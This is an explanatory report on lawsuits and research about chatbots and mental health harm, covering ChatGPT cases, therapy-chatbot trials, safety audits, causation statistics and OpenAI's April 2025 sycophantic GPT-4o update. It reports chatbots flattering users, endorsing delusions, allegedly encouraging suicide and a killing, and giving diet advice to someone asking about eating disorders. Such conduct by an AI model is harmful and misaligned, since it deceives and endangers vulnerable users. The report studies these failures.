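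Adams's estate is suing OpenAI and Microsoft in a California state court, alleging that ChatGPT intensified her son's paranoia and directed it at her, Fortune (2025) reported. Soelberg's estate is suing OpenAI in federal court and goes further, claiming that ChatGPT encouraged him to kill his mother, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*. The estate concedes that Soelberg was "more than ready to believe" in the delusional world ChatGPT helped create, but says the deaths would not have occurred without his relationship with ChatGPT.

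In March 2026, OpenAI first asked the federal court to dismiss or pause the suit because the state case was so similar. Judge Richard Seeborg refused on 13 April. The state case concerns Adams's killing, and the federal case concerns Soelberg's suicide (Daily Journal, 2026). Seeborg wrote that whether ChatGPT encouraged delusions in a way that caused Adams's death is not necessarily the same question as whether it did so in a way that caused Soelberg's. He did not decide either question, and both cases continue.

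The distinction is sensible. A delusion that his mother was poisoning him gives an obvious reason for violence against her, but his suicide could also have followed from his earlier suicidal thoughts or from having just killed her. A jury could reasonably find that ChatGPT contributed to her death but not his.

The table separates what the records show from what the plaintiffs claim and what remains in dispute.

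| Case | Documented | Alleged | Disputed or undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam Raine | He discussed suicide with ChatGPT, which repeatedly directed him to help | OpenAI weakened its safeguards and ignored its own software's warnings | Whether ChatGPT's replies contributed to his death |
| Sewell Setzer III | He had a romantic role play with a character that asked him to "come home" | Character.AI was dangerous and lacked adequate safeguards | Whether the message encouraged suicide and affected what he did |
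| Adams and Soelberg | ChatGPT endorsed his fears about his mother in conversations he posted | ChatGPT encouraged him to kill her | Whether it contributed to her death, his death or both |

All three cases involve harm after use, which is the fourth level of evidence. In Soelberg's case, the failure is also public because anyone could read the posted conversations.

### The other lawsuits

On 6 November 2025, two legal organizations filed seven more suits against OpenAI in California, on behalf of six adults and one teenager. As Fortune (2025) reported, the suits accuse the company of releasing GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic and manipulative. Four of the seven had died by suicide: Amaurie Lacey (17), Zane Shamblin (23), Joshua Enneking (26) and Joe Ceccanti (48). The other three survived, including Allan Brooks. Adler analysed Brooks's month-long conversation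 with ChatGPT.

In February 2026, Murphy's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) grouped these suits with the Raine case, the Adams case and three others. One judge can manage all 12 together, but each plaintiff still has to prove their own claim. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) published the order and the motion that led to it, and described the motion as a partisan presentation.

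The group had about two dozen suits in July, according to Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026), and plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more, with litigation that could last years. In August the judge now in charge, Ethan Schulman, appointed a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side (MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). By December the group had grown to 33, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

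CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* describes a lawsuit that a mother filed in June 2026 over her daughter's death. In July, a California man with bipolar disorder alleged in another lawsuit that ChatGPT had deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide, according to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*. Google is also being sued by the father of Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old who died by suicide in October 2025, over conversations in which Gemini allegedly convinced Gavalas that he was on a mission to free his sentient AI wife.

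Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal advocacy organization, announced three further suits against OpenAI in October. Two plaintiffs, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, say months of conversation with ChatGPT made them psychotic. Both are recovering. The third suit concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died by suicide in April 2026. His family alleges that ChatGPT drew him into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering.

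The organization says that Mathias had no history of mental health problems and that police found no family or emotional cause for his death. This makes an earlier illness less likely but doesn't rule it out, since many teenagers hide their distress. The case may also be the first in the group to involve a newer model. The conversations about suicide took place in March and April 2026, when GPT-5 or a successor had been ChatGPT's default for months.

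Suits over mass shootings are partly about an alleged failure to warn. In April 2026, families of people killed or injured in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, filed seven federal suits against OpenAI. They accuse the company of supplying a defective product and of failing to alert the authorities after it flagged the shooter's account for "gun violence activity and planning" (Michigan Public, 2026). The second accusation would stand even if every reply to the shooter had been appropriate. In a Florida case about a 2025 university shooting, OpenAI has argued that it could not have known the shooter's plans and had no duty to warn (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

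Florida also sued OpenAI in June 2026, and the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) write in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded safety claims, especially to parents. The states' examples include encouraging delusions, giving dangerous medical advice, and promoting suicide or failing to discourage it.

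The states behind the eight suits used the same outside lawyers, and the complaints share long identical passages, so the suits may not reflect eight separate investigations. A state could win without proving that ChatGPT contributed to anyone's death, because a claim of deception depends mainly on what OpenAI told the public and whether it was true.

The number of lawsuits is a poor guide to how common harm is. Families are more likely to sue after a death than after a frightening episode that the user survives, lawyers prefer cases with chat logs, and some users would die by suicide whatever ChatGPT wrote.

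### How courts decide on cause

None of the three main cases had produced a ruling on causation by December 2026. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (December 1, 2026) describes families who are still learning whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), from a University of Minnesota law journal, predicts that the negligence and wrongful death claims will probably depend on causation and the facts of each case.

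California courts usually ask whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in causing the harm. The state's Supreme Court endorsed that test in *Mitchell v. Gonzales*, a 1991 case about a child's drowning. Under the standard jury instruction, a substantial factor is one that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm. It must be more than remote or trivial, but it need not be the only cause. Conduct usually fails the test if the same harm would have happened without it.

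Adam Raine's earlier suicidal thoughts would not automatically defeat his parents' claim, because a jury could find that both his history and ChatGPT's replies were substantial factors. Defendants are also generally liable for injuring an unusually vulnerable person, even if most people would have been unharmed. But families face a separate obstacle because courts have traditionally treated suicide as an independent act that relieves others of liability, though there are exceptions.

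A jury and a scientist may make different comparisons. In a case about defective design, the jury considers what would have happened with a safer product. A scientist studying the overall effect of chatbots might instead compare users with people who don't use them. For example, a teenager who died after ChatGPT discouraged him from telling his parents might have lived if it had urged him to tell them, but died anyway if he had never used it. By the jury's comparison, ChatGPT's design would have caused his death, even though he would also have died without a chatbot.

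Courts and scientists also require different amounts of proof. A civil jury needs to be only slightly more than 50% sure, and it can rely on one person's chat log, relatives' testimony and a psychiatrist's opinion. A scientist would want to compare outcomes for similar people who received different replies, and to see the finding repeated in other studies.

Lawsuits over drugs and chemicals have long faced this problem. Courts in those cases often consider first whether a product can cause the illness at all (general causation), then whether it did so in the plaintiff's case (specific causation). A statistic can connect the two. If *R* is the risk among people exposed to the product divided by the risk among similar people who were not, the share of exposed cases that would not have occurred without the product is

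(*R* − 1) ÷ *R*.

For example, if three in every 100,000 exposed people die, compared with two in every 100,000 similar people, *R* is 1.5 and the share is one-third. If nothing else is known about a particular death, the product probably did not cause it. If six in every 100,000 exposed people died, *R* would be 3 and the share two-thirds. The share reaches 50% when the risk doubles, so some courts look for studies showing at least a doubling. The formula assumes that the two groups are otherwise alike, and it can miss deaths that the product only made happen sooner.

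Nobody has measured *R* for suicide and chatbots, but evidence about one person can considerably raise or lower the odds that a chatbot contributed to his death. If a user wrote that he had decided to tell his mother that evening, and the chatbot talked him out of it, that exchange would raise the odds and be far more informative than an average. A detailed plan that he made before he ever used the chatbot would lower them.

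A family could win in court even if nobody knew how much ChatGPT raises the risk of suicide for other teenagers. In the Raine case, jurors might read the whole log, find a psychiatrist persuasive and decide that ChatGPT's replies were probably a substantial factor in Adam's death. Their judgment could be careful, but if they were 60% sure, they would be accepting a 40% chance of being wrong. Another jury might weigh the same log differently.

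A family could lose even if a large experiment showed that a sycophantic model worsens suicidal thoughts, because their relative might have stopped using it months before he died. They could also lose on grounds unrelated to cause. According to The San Francisco Focal, OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, and Futurism notes that product liability law applies to products and not to services. If the court agreed, the product liability claims could fail before a jury heard any evidence about why someone died.

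## Trials and everyday use of chatbots built for therapy

The lawsuits over deaths concern ChatGPT, Character.AI and Gemini, none of which is designed to provide therapy. A company that builds a chatbot for therapy can train it on clinical material, limit what it discusses and have clinicians check its replies. These chatbots still fail, but there is much less evidence that they have seriously harmed anyone, and they also have far fewer users.

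### Tessa's diet advice

In spring 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, was closing its helpline and promoting a chatbot called Tessa. Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had once had an eating disorder, tried it. Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) reports that she asked how Tessa supported people with eating disorders, and it soon gave her a weight-loss target and a daily calorie limit. Such advice can make an eating disorder worse. NEDA withdrew Tessa on 30 May, less than a day after Maxwell sent it screenshots.

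The researchers who built Tessa gave it only prewritten replies. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, who helped lead the team, said that by design "it couldn't go off the rails." But in 2022 Cass, the company that ran Tessa, added a question-and-answer feature that used generative AI to write new replies. Cass said its contract with NEDA covered the change, while NEDA said nobody had told it.

The diet advice Maxwell received probably came from Tessa's new feature, but Michigan Public does not name the model behind it, so this is only a probable language-model failure. It is also a borderline case of real use, because Maxwell was using a released product to test it, not to get help.

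Tessa made mistakes even before it could generate its own replies. *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) reviewed conversations with 2,409 users of the scripted version. Tessa asked one user what they liked about themselves, and the user wrote that they hated their appearance and had no friends. Tessa replied, "Keep on recognizing your great qualities!" Another user wrote that they had felt best about their body when underweight, and Tessa praised them for recognizing a moment of confidence.

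*Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* argues that Tessa was never truly rule-based, because it used an AI algorithm to classify messages as positive or negative. The scripted Tessa could badly misclassify a user's message, but it could not generate a diet plan, because the algorithm only helped choose between replies that people had written.

Chan and colleagues replaced most of the automatic praise with neutral wording, and afterwards found only minor errors in 26,305 lines of users' comments. Reading the transcripts took them at most 60 hours over six months. Developers of a generative chatbot can also read transcripts, but after they correct one bad reply, the model may still produce a similar one later.

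### Therabot and the clinicians who watched it

Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) announced the first clinical trial of a generative therapy chatbot, Therabot. It was trained on dialogues that an expert team wrote to resemble cognitive behavioural therapy, according to Psychiatric News (2025). Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau's *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* studied 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or an eating disorder. The researchers randomly assigned 106 of them to use Therabot and put the rest on a waiting list.

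Among Therabot users, symptoms fell by an average of 51% for depression, 31% for anxiety and 19% for eating disorders. These figures compare users with themselves at the start of the trial, and some would have improved anyway. The Therabot group also improved more than the waiting list, which is a better measure of the benefit. But people on a waiting list know they are getting nothing yet, so the trial can't separate the effect of Therabot's therapy from the effects of daily prompts, attention and the expectation of feeling better.

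Clinicians monitoring Therabot's messages contacted participants 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts, and another 13 times to correct something Therabot had written, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbot effectively treats depression, anxiety, eating disorders*. If each correction involved a different person, about one user in eight needed one. The count doesn't show how serious the errors were, and nobody knows what would have happened without the corrections.

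Michael Heinz, who led the study, told Digital Health Insights that "no generative AI agent is ready to operate fully autonomously in mental health", and he included Therabot in that warning.

### Trials that compared chatbots with something else

A better test gives the comparison group another treatment. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, randomly assigned 147 adults to one of three groups for three weeks. The first used ChatMind, an app that delivers a short, structured therapy focused on practical solutions. The second talked to ChatGPT as if it were a therapist, and the third got no treatment.

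On one of two depression scales, both chatbot groups improved more than the untreated group, by almost the same amount (0.47 standard deviations for ChatMind and 0.44 for ChatGPT). Neither did significantly better than the untreated group on the other depression scale, on anxiety or on well-being. The trial was too small to prove that the two chatbots were equally good, but its results don't suggest that the therapy app was better.

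In this trial, ChatGPT ran mainly on GPT-4o, the now-retired model used in most of the donated chat logs and involved in several of the lawsuits over deaths. It still seemed to help, and the team recorded no adverse events, so a therapy chatbot that does well in a similar trial has met a standard that GPT-4o also met. The trial lasted three weeks, assigned only 60 people to ChatGPT, and excluded anyone in psychiatric treatment.

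Other comparisons have also failed to show much advantage for specialized design. *GenAI-DBT* (2026) compared 45 participants assigned to a chatbot designed to teach mindfulness skills, a general chatbot, or a web page. People with the specialized chatbot had longer conversations than people with the general one, but changes in mindfulness and control of emotions did not differ significantly between the three groups. Common Sense Media's *AI Mental Health Apps* (2026) cites a comparison in which users of ELIZA, the 1960s keyword program, improved more than users of a purpose-built AI chatbot.

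The largest trial with an active comparison had a more favourable result. Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, in *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms* (2026), randomly assigned 995 distressed Israeli students to a platform called Kai, face-to-face group therapy or a waiting list. After 12 weeks, anxiety had fallen 2.17 points more with Kai than with group therapy, on a scale from 0 to 21.

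However, Kai's advantage over the waiting list for anxiety was 2.15 points, almost the same as its advantage over group therapy. Group therapy had done no better for anxiety than waiting, so it was a weak standard to beat. HCPLive reported that Kai reduced depression more than the waiting list did, but no more than group therapy after adjustment. Kai made no difference to post-traumatic stress.

Shoshani is also chief psychologist at the company that makes Kai. The students had mild to moderate distress, and Kai included exercises and journaling as well as conversation, according to PsyPost's *Conversational AI shows promise in easing symptoms of anxiety and depression*. According to EurekAlert!, a human support team was on call around the clock and received an alert when the system detected acute distress. The trial tested that whole service, so its results may not apply to a chatbot without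 human support.

Results for anxiety also vary between trials. The meta-analysis *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots* combined ten studies and found a moderate benefit for depression, but it found no significant effect across eight studies of anxiety.

### Six months of everyday use in Mexico

*The Well-Being Effects of Digital Mental Health Care* (Angelucci, Fábregas and Vazquez, 2026) reports a trial that came much closer to ordinary use. The University of Texas economists gave a random half of 1,964 Mexican women with mild to severe distress free access to Mindsurf, a commercial app with an AI chatbot, to use as much or as little as they liked. The economists declared no financial ties to the company.

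Over six months, mental health in the Mindsurf group improved by 0.29 standard deviations relative to the comparison group. Severe depression was 27% less common, at roughly 7% instead of 10%, and severe anxiety was 14% less common. This is some of the best evidence that a therapy chatbot does not usually make distressed people worse, because the comparison group shows what would have happened without it.

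An overall improvement can hide harm to individuals. In groups of this size, a fall from 10% to about 7% means roughly 26 fewer women with severe depression. The result would be the same if the app had ended severe depression in 36 women and caused it in ten others. The team also could not read the conversations, so it could not count bad replies.

The main outcomes were depression, anxiety, stress and well-being, which would not reveal a new delusion. The eight-question depression questionnaire omits the usual question about suicidal thoughts. Use averaged only about four hours over six months, less than the 13-year-old in Aquilina's case report recalled spending with her chatbot in a single night.

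### How many people it takes to see a rare harm

Small trials can easily miss rare harms. If each person has a risk *p* of some harm, the chance that none of *n* people suffers it is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper limit on the risk is the value of *p* at which that chance drops to 5%, which is about 3/*n* when *p* is small. If 100 people use a chatbot and nobody is harmed, the true risk could still be about 3%.

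*Safety Evaluation of a Clinical-Grade Generative AI Agent* describes a chatbot that taught therapy skills to 85 American adults for two weeks, with no serious adverse events. By this rule, the risk of such an event could still have been as high as 3.5%. The table applies the rule to this study and the trials above.

| Chatbot | People assigned to it | Highest risk that zero cases would leave plausible |
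|---|---|---|
| ChatMind | 44 | 6.8% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-4o) | 60 | 5.0% |
| Therapy-skills chatbot | 85 | 3.5% |
| Therabot | 106 | 2.8% |
| Kai | 336 | 0.9% |
| Mindsurf | 982 | 0.3% |

For Therabot, Kai and Mindsurf, the last column shows the most reassurance a trial of that size could give about any particular harm if no cases occurred, the researchers followed everyone, and they would have noticed a case.

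Counting replies instead of people makes harm look rarer. The study of 85 adults found no harmful replies among about 12,000, and reports the rate as fewer than 1 in 12,000. But the 95% upper limit on the true rate is about 1 in 4,000. Each person received about 140 replies, so at that limit about one user in 28 could have received a harmful reply within two weeks.

Researchers would need 30,000 users to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a harm that affects 1 user in 10,000. Showing that the chatbot contributed is much harder if the harm also happens without chatbots. Suppose two people in every thousand are hospitalized with psychosis each year, and a chatbot raises that to 2.2. A trial would need about 820,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase.

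Supervision makes harm even harder to detect in trials. Trial staff may exclude the people most at risk, limit how long the study lasts and step in when a reply is dangerous. These measures protect participants, but they also remove many of the conditions in the case reports, where people talked to a chatbot for hours at night without anyone else knowing. A supervised trial therefore measures the safety of the chatbot combined with clinician oversight.

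### What Slingshot found in Ash's conversations

Slingshot AI, a New York start-up, makes Ash, a free app that uses a model trained on anonymized psychotherapy data. In November 2025, Aguilar (2025), a reporter for the health news site STAT, wrote that a 300-person study in which Ash users' depression and anxiety improved had landed "with a thud". By then the company had stopped marketing Ash as a therapy chatbot, according to The Star's *Are AI therapy chatbots safe to use?* (2025). In January 2026 it withdrew Ash from the United Kingdom, citing concerns about regulations (Aguilar, 2026, *FDA clears AI to detect 14 conditions from CT. What's next?*).

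Soon afterwards Slingshot released *Beyond Simulations*, a study of unsupervised use. Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) randomly sampled 20,000 conversations from September and December 2025, all from users who had agreed to share their data for research. They looked for conversations about suicide or self-harm in which Ash had not offered crisis resources, such as a hotline number. They counted conversations, not users, so the results can't show the risk per person.

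A language model read each conversation four times and flagged possible cases. Some of these had already triggered Ash's separate safety software, which displays crisis resources. Clinicians read the other flagged cases.

| Stage | Conversations |
|---|---|
| Random sample | 20,000 |
| Flagged by the language model | 800 |
| Already caught by Ash's safety software | 456 |
| Read by clinicians | 344 |
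| Confirmed by clinicians as involving suicide or self-harm | 80 |
| No crisis resources offered | 3 |

All three failures concerned self-harm, not suicide. In one, the user wrote an ambiguous abbreviation at the end of the conversation. In another, Ash got the user to promise to contact someone but gave no hotline number. In the third, Ash calmed the user without mentioning outside help, and the user wrote afterwards that the urge had gone away.

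Stamatis and colleagues report a failure rate of 0.38%, or three of 800 flagged conversations. But clinicians found no suicide or self-harm content in 264 of them, so Ash could not have failed in those. Ash failed in three (3.8%) of the 80 conversations where clinicians confirmed such content and the safety software had missed it. If the 456 conversations that the software caught all contained such content too, the failure rate for the whole system was still low, at three in 536, or 0.6%.

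The language model could also have overlooked cases, so the team had clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations without knowing what the software had found. Six involved suicide or self-harm, and Ash had offered crisis resources in all six. By the 3/*n* rule, failures could make up at most about 0.5% of all conversations. This figure sounds very safe mainly because it covers all conversations, and 99% of those the clinicians read raised no such risk.

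Six risky conversations are too few to show how well Ash handles risk. If Ash failed in 39% of risky conversations, it would still have about a 5% chance of getting all six right. The larger audit makes a failure rate that high unlikely, provided the language model flagged most of the risky conversations. The model flagged all six in the random check, but with so few cases, its true detection rate could be as low as 54%.

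The psychiatrist Thomas Insel, a former director of the US National Institute of Mental Health, called the results reassuring but described the failure count as a lower bound (Insel (2026), in *Chatbot Safety*). He also said there is little evidence that showing a hotline number works. In the one study of uptake he cites, about a third of users said they would follow through, and nobody verified how many called. The audit would therefore count a poor conversation as a success if it included the number, and it counts the conversation with the user who reported feeling better as a failure.

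The audit did not check for endorsed delusions, mania or harmful diet advice, so it can't show whether Ash would have avoided the failures in the donated ChatGPT logs, or how Ash's rate compares with Claude's 1 severe reality distortion in 1,300 conversations. Four of the six authors worked for Slingshot, and the transcripts are private to protect users, so outsiders can't repeat the analysis.

### An independent test of five apps

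The nonprofit Common Sense Media and Stanford's Brainstorm Lab tested five mental health apps using fictional teenage users. Anyone could download Wysa, Earkick and Youper, while Alongside and Sonar reach students through schools. The testers found that apps in both groups missed warning signs and handled crises poorly. They also criticized the apps' constant reassurance, which can worsen obsessive-compulsive disorder.

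The school apps did better because people were involved. When testers simulated a crisis in Alongside and Sonar, someone called the fictional student's guardian and notified the school within 15 minutes. But Alongside labelled at least one message about suicidal thoughts "Risk Level: None", so a busy counsellor might not have opened it.

These failures occurred in tests, as did those of the commercial therapy bots that Moore and colleagues tried in 2025. Common Sense Media rated Wysa's consumer app "unacceptable" for teenagers. It published no scores for Earkick and Youper, which disappeared from app stores during the assessment, and it found no evidence that their users were notified or referred to other care.

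### Why most known cases involve other products

Most of the lawsuits and the Human Line Project's reports involve ChatGPT, but that could be largely because far more people use it. Wysa has about 6 million users, while ChatGPT had more than 900 million a week in February 2026. If a tenth of ChatGPT's users sought emotional support, they would outnumber Wysa's users 15 to one, and equal risk per user would lead to about 15 ChatGPT cases for every Wysa case.

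Harm from smaller products may also go unreported. In the British study *Digital mental health technology user and public perspectives*, most users said they would not report harm even if they recognized it. They would not know how, doubted that reporting would make a difference, or expected it to be too hard while they were unwell.

Therapy chatbots may also be safer per user than general-purpose ones. Mindsurf's chatbot, for example, keeps to mental health topics, so it is less likely to spend a month reinforcing a user's delusion about a breakthrough in physics. In scripted tests by Stamatis and colleagues, Slingshot's chatbot Ash gave harmful replies to 6.2% of prompts about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs, compared with 18% to 52% for six general-purpose models. But Slingshot ran those tests itself, and no trial has been large enough to compare rates of serious harm.

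### If the alternative is no care

Developers argue that critics compare chatbots with a good therapist even though many users would otherwise have no support. Slingshot AI made this case in slides for the US Food and Drug Administration. Stamatis and colleagues cite an estimate that only 6.9% of people with mental disorders worldwide receive effective treatment. In the United States, the median wait for psychiatric care is between 43 and 67 days. Mexico has one psychiatrist per 100,000 people. Angelucci and colleagues put the cost of Mindsurf at about a dollar per user per month.

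If a cheap app helps many people a little and rarely harms anyone, withholding it also does harm. The Mexican trial supports this argument and weakens the objection that apps keep people away from therapists, because women with access to Mindsurf were 35% more likely to have seen a therapist in the past month.

Critics reply that a bad service can be worse than none. Common Sense Media warns that a teenager who trusts an app because it seems clinical may not look for other help when it fails. The people with the fewest alternatives may also be too ill for the trial results to apply well to them. Lazzaro (2025) reported in *The creator of an AI therapy app shut it down* that Joe Braidwood closed his therapy app, Yara AI, after deciding it was too dangerous.

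People without a therapy chatbot may still have other sources of help. NEDA promoted Tessa while closing a helpline staffed by people, although its chief executive later said the two decisions were separate. Anyone who can download a therapy app can usually open ChatGPT too, so a developer who justifies an app by pointing to a lack of access to care should also show that it is safer or more helpful than ChatGPT. In Kuta and colleagues' trial, ChatMind did not significantly outperform ChatGPT on any measure.

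## Whether the chatbot caused the harm, and how often

A randomised trial can show roughly what would have happened without a chatbot, because some participants don't get one. Nobody has that comparison for the people who became psychotic or died after months of talking to ChatGPT. Investigators judging whether the chatbot contributed have to estimate what would have happened to each person without it, and several explanations often fit the same facts.

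### Rival explanations for the same illness

Coincidence is the simplest alternative explanation for harm that follows chatbot use. When about a billion people use a product every week, some will fall ill or die in any given month, many of them for reasons unrelated to it.

People may also use a chatbot more because they are already becoming ill. Karthik Sarma, a UCSF psychiatrist who co-wrote the report on Ms. A, has a patient who takes a lot of showers when becoming manic. Sarma told López González that the showers are a symptom of the mania, not its cause. Diel and colleagues cite evidence that people in the early stages of a first psychotic episode often search the internet about their strange perceptions. If someone asked ChatGPT instead, their chat history would start after the illness began but before the diagnosis.

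The chatbot use and the psychosis could have a shared cause. Ms. A was short of sleep and taking a stimulant, and the man Shah and Morrin describe had used several drugs. Lack of sleep is hard to classify as a shared cause or an effect of the chatbot, though, because a chatbot that is always available may keep people awake. In that case, lost sleep is one of the ways the chatbot does harm, and comparing only people who had slept equally badly would hide that part of its effect.

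Finally, the delusion might have formed anyway around another subject. People had delusions about earlier technologies too. *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, a narrative review, accepts this but argues that chatbots differ because they answer, and so can help build the belief. Even someone who would have become deluded without a chatbot might hold the belief more firmly, or refuse treatment for longer, after a chatbot agreed with it.

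| Explanation | What would have happened without the chatbot | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Coincidence | The same illness at the same time | The person acted on something the chatbot had made up |
| Early symptom | The same illness at the same time | Heavy use began while the person was clearly well |
| Shared cause | The same illness, from the same lack of sleep or drug use | The chatbot was what kept the person awake |
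| Another subject | An equally severe delusion about something else | The belief grew or weakened as the chatbot's replies changed |
| Contribution | No illness, or a later or milder one | Similar people without a chatbot became just as ill |

More than one row can apply to the same person. In *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026) consider it equally plausible that an existing vulnerability leads to intensive use, which then makes the illness worse.

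Two specialists who appear to disagree about cause both accept that a chatbot could harm someone already prone to mental illness. UCSF Magazine's *Can AI Cause Psychosis?* answers its headline with "Probably not". In it, Sarma thinks a chatbot is unlikely to trigger psychosis in someone with no underlying vulnerability, but accepts that it could worsen a vulnerable person's episode or bring it on sooner. In Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*, Søren Dinesen Østergaard is "quite certain that there is a causal relationship" in people prone to mental illness, but calls his own opinion "quite uninteresting" until someone tests it.

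### Why a count of deaths cannot settle the matter

The World Health Organization (WHO) estimates that 727,000 people died by suicide in 2021. IASP's *New WHO Suicide Data Reaffirms Urgent Need for Global Prevention Efforts* (2025) gives the rate as 8.9 per 100,000 people, adjusted for age. WHO's *World Suicide Prevention Day 2026* still lists the 2021 estimates among its key publications. Suppose ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users, the number OpenAI reported in February 2026, died by suicide at about that rate:

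900,000,000 × 9 ÷ 100,000 = 81,000 deaths a year.

That is about 220 a day, even if ChatGPT made no difference to anyone. By November 2026 it had 1.2 billion weekly users, according to Sacra, which would raise the annual figure to 108,000. The real number could be well above or below these estimates, because ChatGPT's users differ from the world's population in age, country and health, but it would almost certainly still be in the tens of thousands.

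Many of these people would have told ChatGPT how they felt, since people confide in it, including some who are suicidal. Insel makes the same point about therapy. He cites an older report that about half of those who die by suicide were being treated for a mental disorder at the time. People seek treatment when they are at risk, so few would conclude that treatment causes suicide. Insel thinks the question is whether chatbots make things better or worse.

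The known cases can't show whether chatbots caused the harm, or how often. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) cites figures linking serious delusional spirals to at least 14 deaths. That is too few to show an increase over the 81,000 suicides expected among ChatGPT users each year, but a real increase could also go unnoticed. If ChatGPT raised or lowered its users' risk by 1%, about 810 more or fewer people would die each year. The world suicide rate fell from 9.0 to 8.9 per 100,000 between 2019 and 2021, and a change of that size alone would shift the expected total by 900.

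Even a perfect count of deaths would show only ChatGPT's net effect. If ChatGPT persuaded 2,000 people to seek help in time to save their lives and contributed to the deaths of 1,000 others, total deaths would fall by 1,000. The families of those who died would still be right that ChatGPT had contributed.

### What the conversations add

A chat log can reveal a specific connection between what the chatbot wrote and what the person did next, which we wouldn't expect if a death or breakdown were a coincidence. When a chatbot invents a claim, and the user repeats it for the first time the next day and acts on it, coincidence is a poor explanation. One example is the refusal of medication by Shah and Morrin's patient.

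Such an exchange is stronger evidence that the chatbot contributed to the harm if it rarely appears in the logs of people the chatbot did not harm. Suppose an investigator thinks, before reading a log, that there is a 10% chance the chatbot contributed, or odds of 1 to 9. She then finds an exchange that appears in 60% of logs where a chatbot contributed and 5% of logs where it did not. The exchange is 12 times as common in the first group, so the odds become 12 to 9, a probability of 57%. If it appeared in 30% of the logs where a chatbot did not contribute, it would be only twice as common in the first group, and the probability would rise to 18%.

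All these percentages are invented, because nobody has collected enough logs from similar users who stayed well. Until someone does, readers can't tell how strongly a shocking exchange suggests that the chatbot contributed to the harm.

A harmful conversation can also look safe in a log. Sarma describes a patient who worries about her health and asks ChatGPT about the same ache 20 times a day. Each reply is suitably reassuring, so someone grading each one would find no failure, but the repetition could make her anxiety worse. Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, add that two people can write similar messages when one might be calm and open to doubt and the other sleepless and certain. To tell them apart, researchers need to measure something about the person as well as the text.

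### Order, recurrence and amount of use

Because a cause has to come before its effect, the most useful dates in a chat log are those of the user's first delusional message and the chatbot's first endorsement of the belief. The date of the first chat is less useful, since most people have used a chatbot for ordinary tasks. Ms. A brought the idea about her brother to ChatGPT herself, and it reassured her before she reached hospital. That order is consistent with the chatbot having strengthened her belief, but does not suggest that the chatbot started it.

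Mehta and colleagues found in the donated logs that chatbots influenced users. Here too, the suspected cause came before the effect, but that order doesn't rule out an illness that was getting worse anyway.

If the harm returns when someone resumes using a chatbot, that is another possible sign that the chatbot caused it. Doctors who suspect that a drug caused a reaction check whether the reaction stops when the patient stops taking the drug and returns when they restart it. Ms. A similarly relapsed after going back to ChatGPT, but lost sleep and a change of medication explain the relapse at least as well.

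Stronger evidence would come from a patient who relapsed each time they returned to the chatbot, despite sleeping well and taking the same medication. Nobody could ethically arrange this, so doctors would have to record it when it happened.

If chatbots contribute, heavier use should usually go with more harm. Morrin and colleagues found intensive use in 42 of 185 reports (22.7%) from the Human Line Project. Among the 64 accounts that gave a length of use, the median was 12 months. The researchers suggest that risk may build up over sustained use. But many people who had no trouble had also been using ChatGPT for a year by then, and without the same figures for unharmed users, it is impossible to tell whether 12 months is long.

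Varadarajan and colleagues' survey found no clear relationship between how often people used chatbots and how often they reported harmful replies. Even a strong relationship would not by itself show that chatbots caused harm, because people who are getting worse may use a chatbot more.

### The sycophantic update of April 2025

OpenAI accidentally gave researchers something close to a natural experiment when it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The release began on 24 April 2025 and reached all users by the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version tried to please users by "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions" and reinforcing negative emotions. On 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about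 a day.

OpenAI traced the problem to training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes replies, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes, which had each looked useful alone, together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

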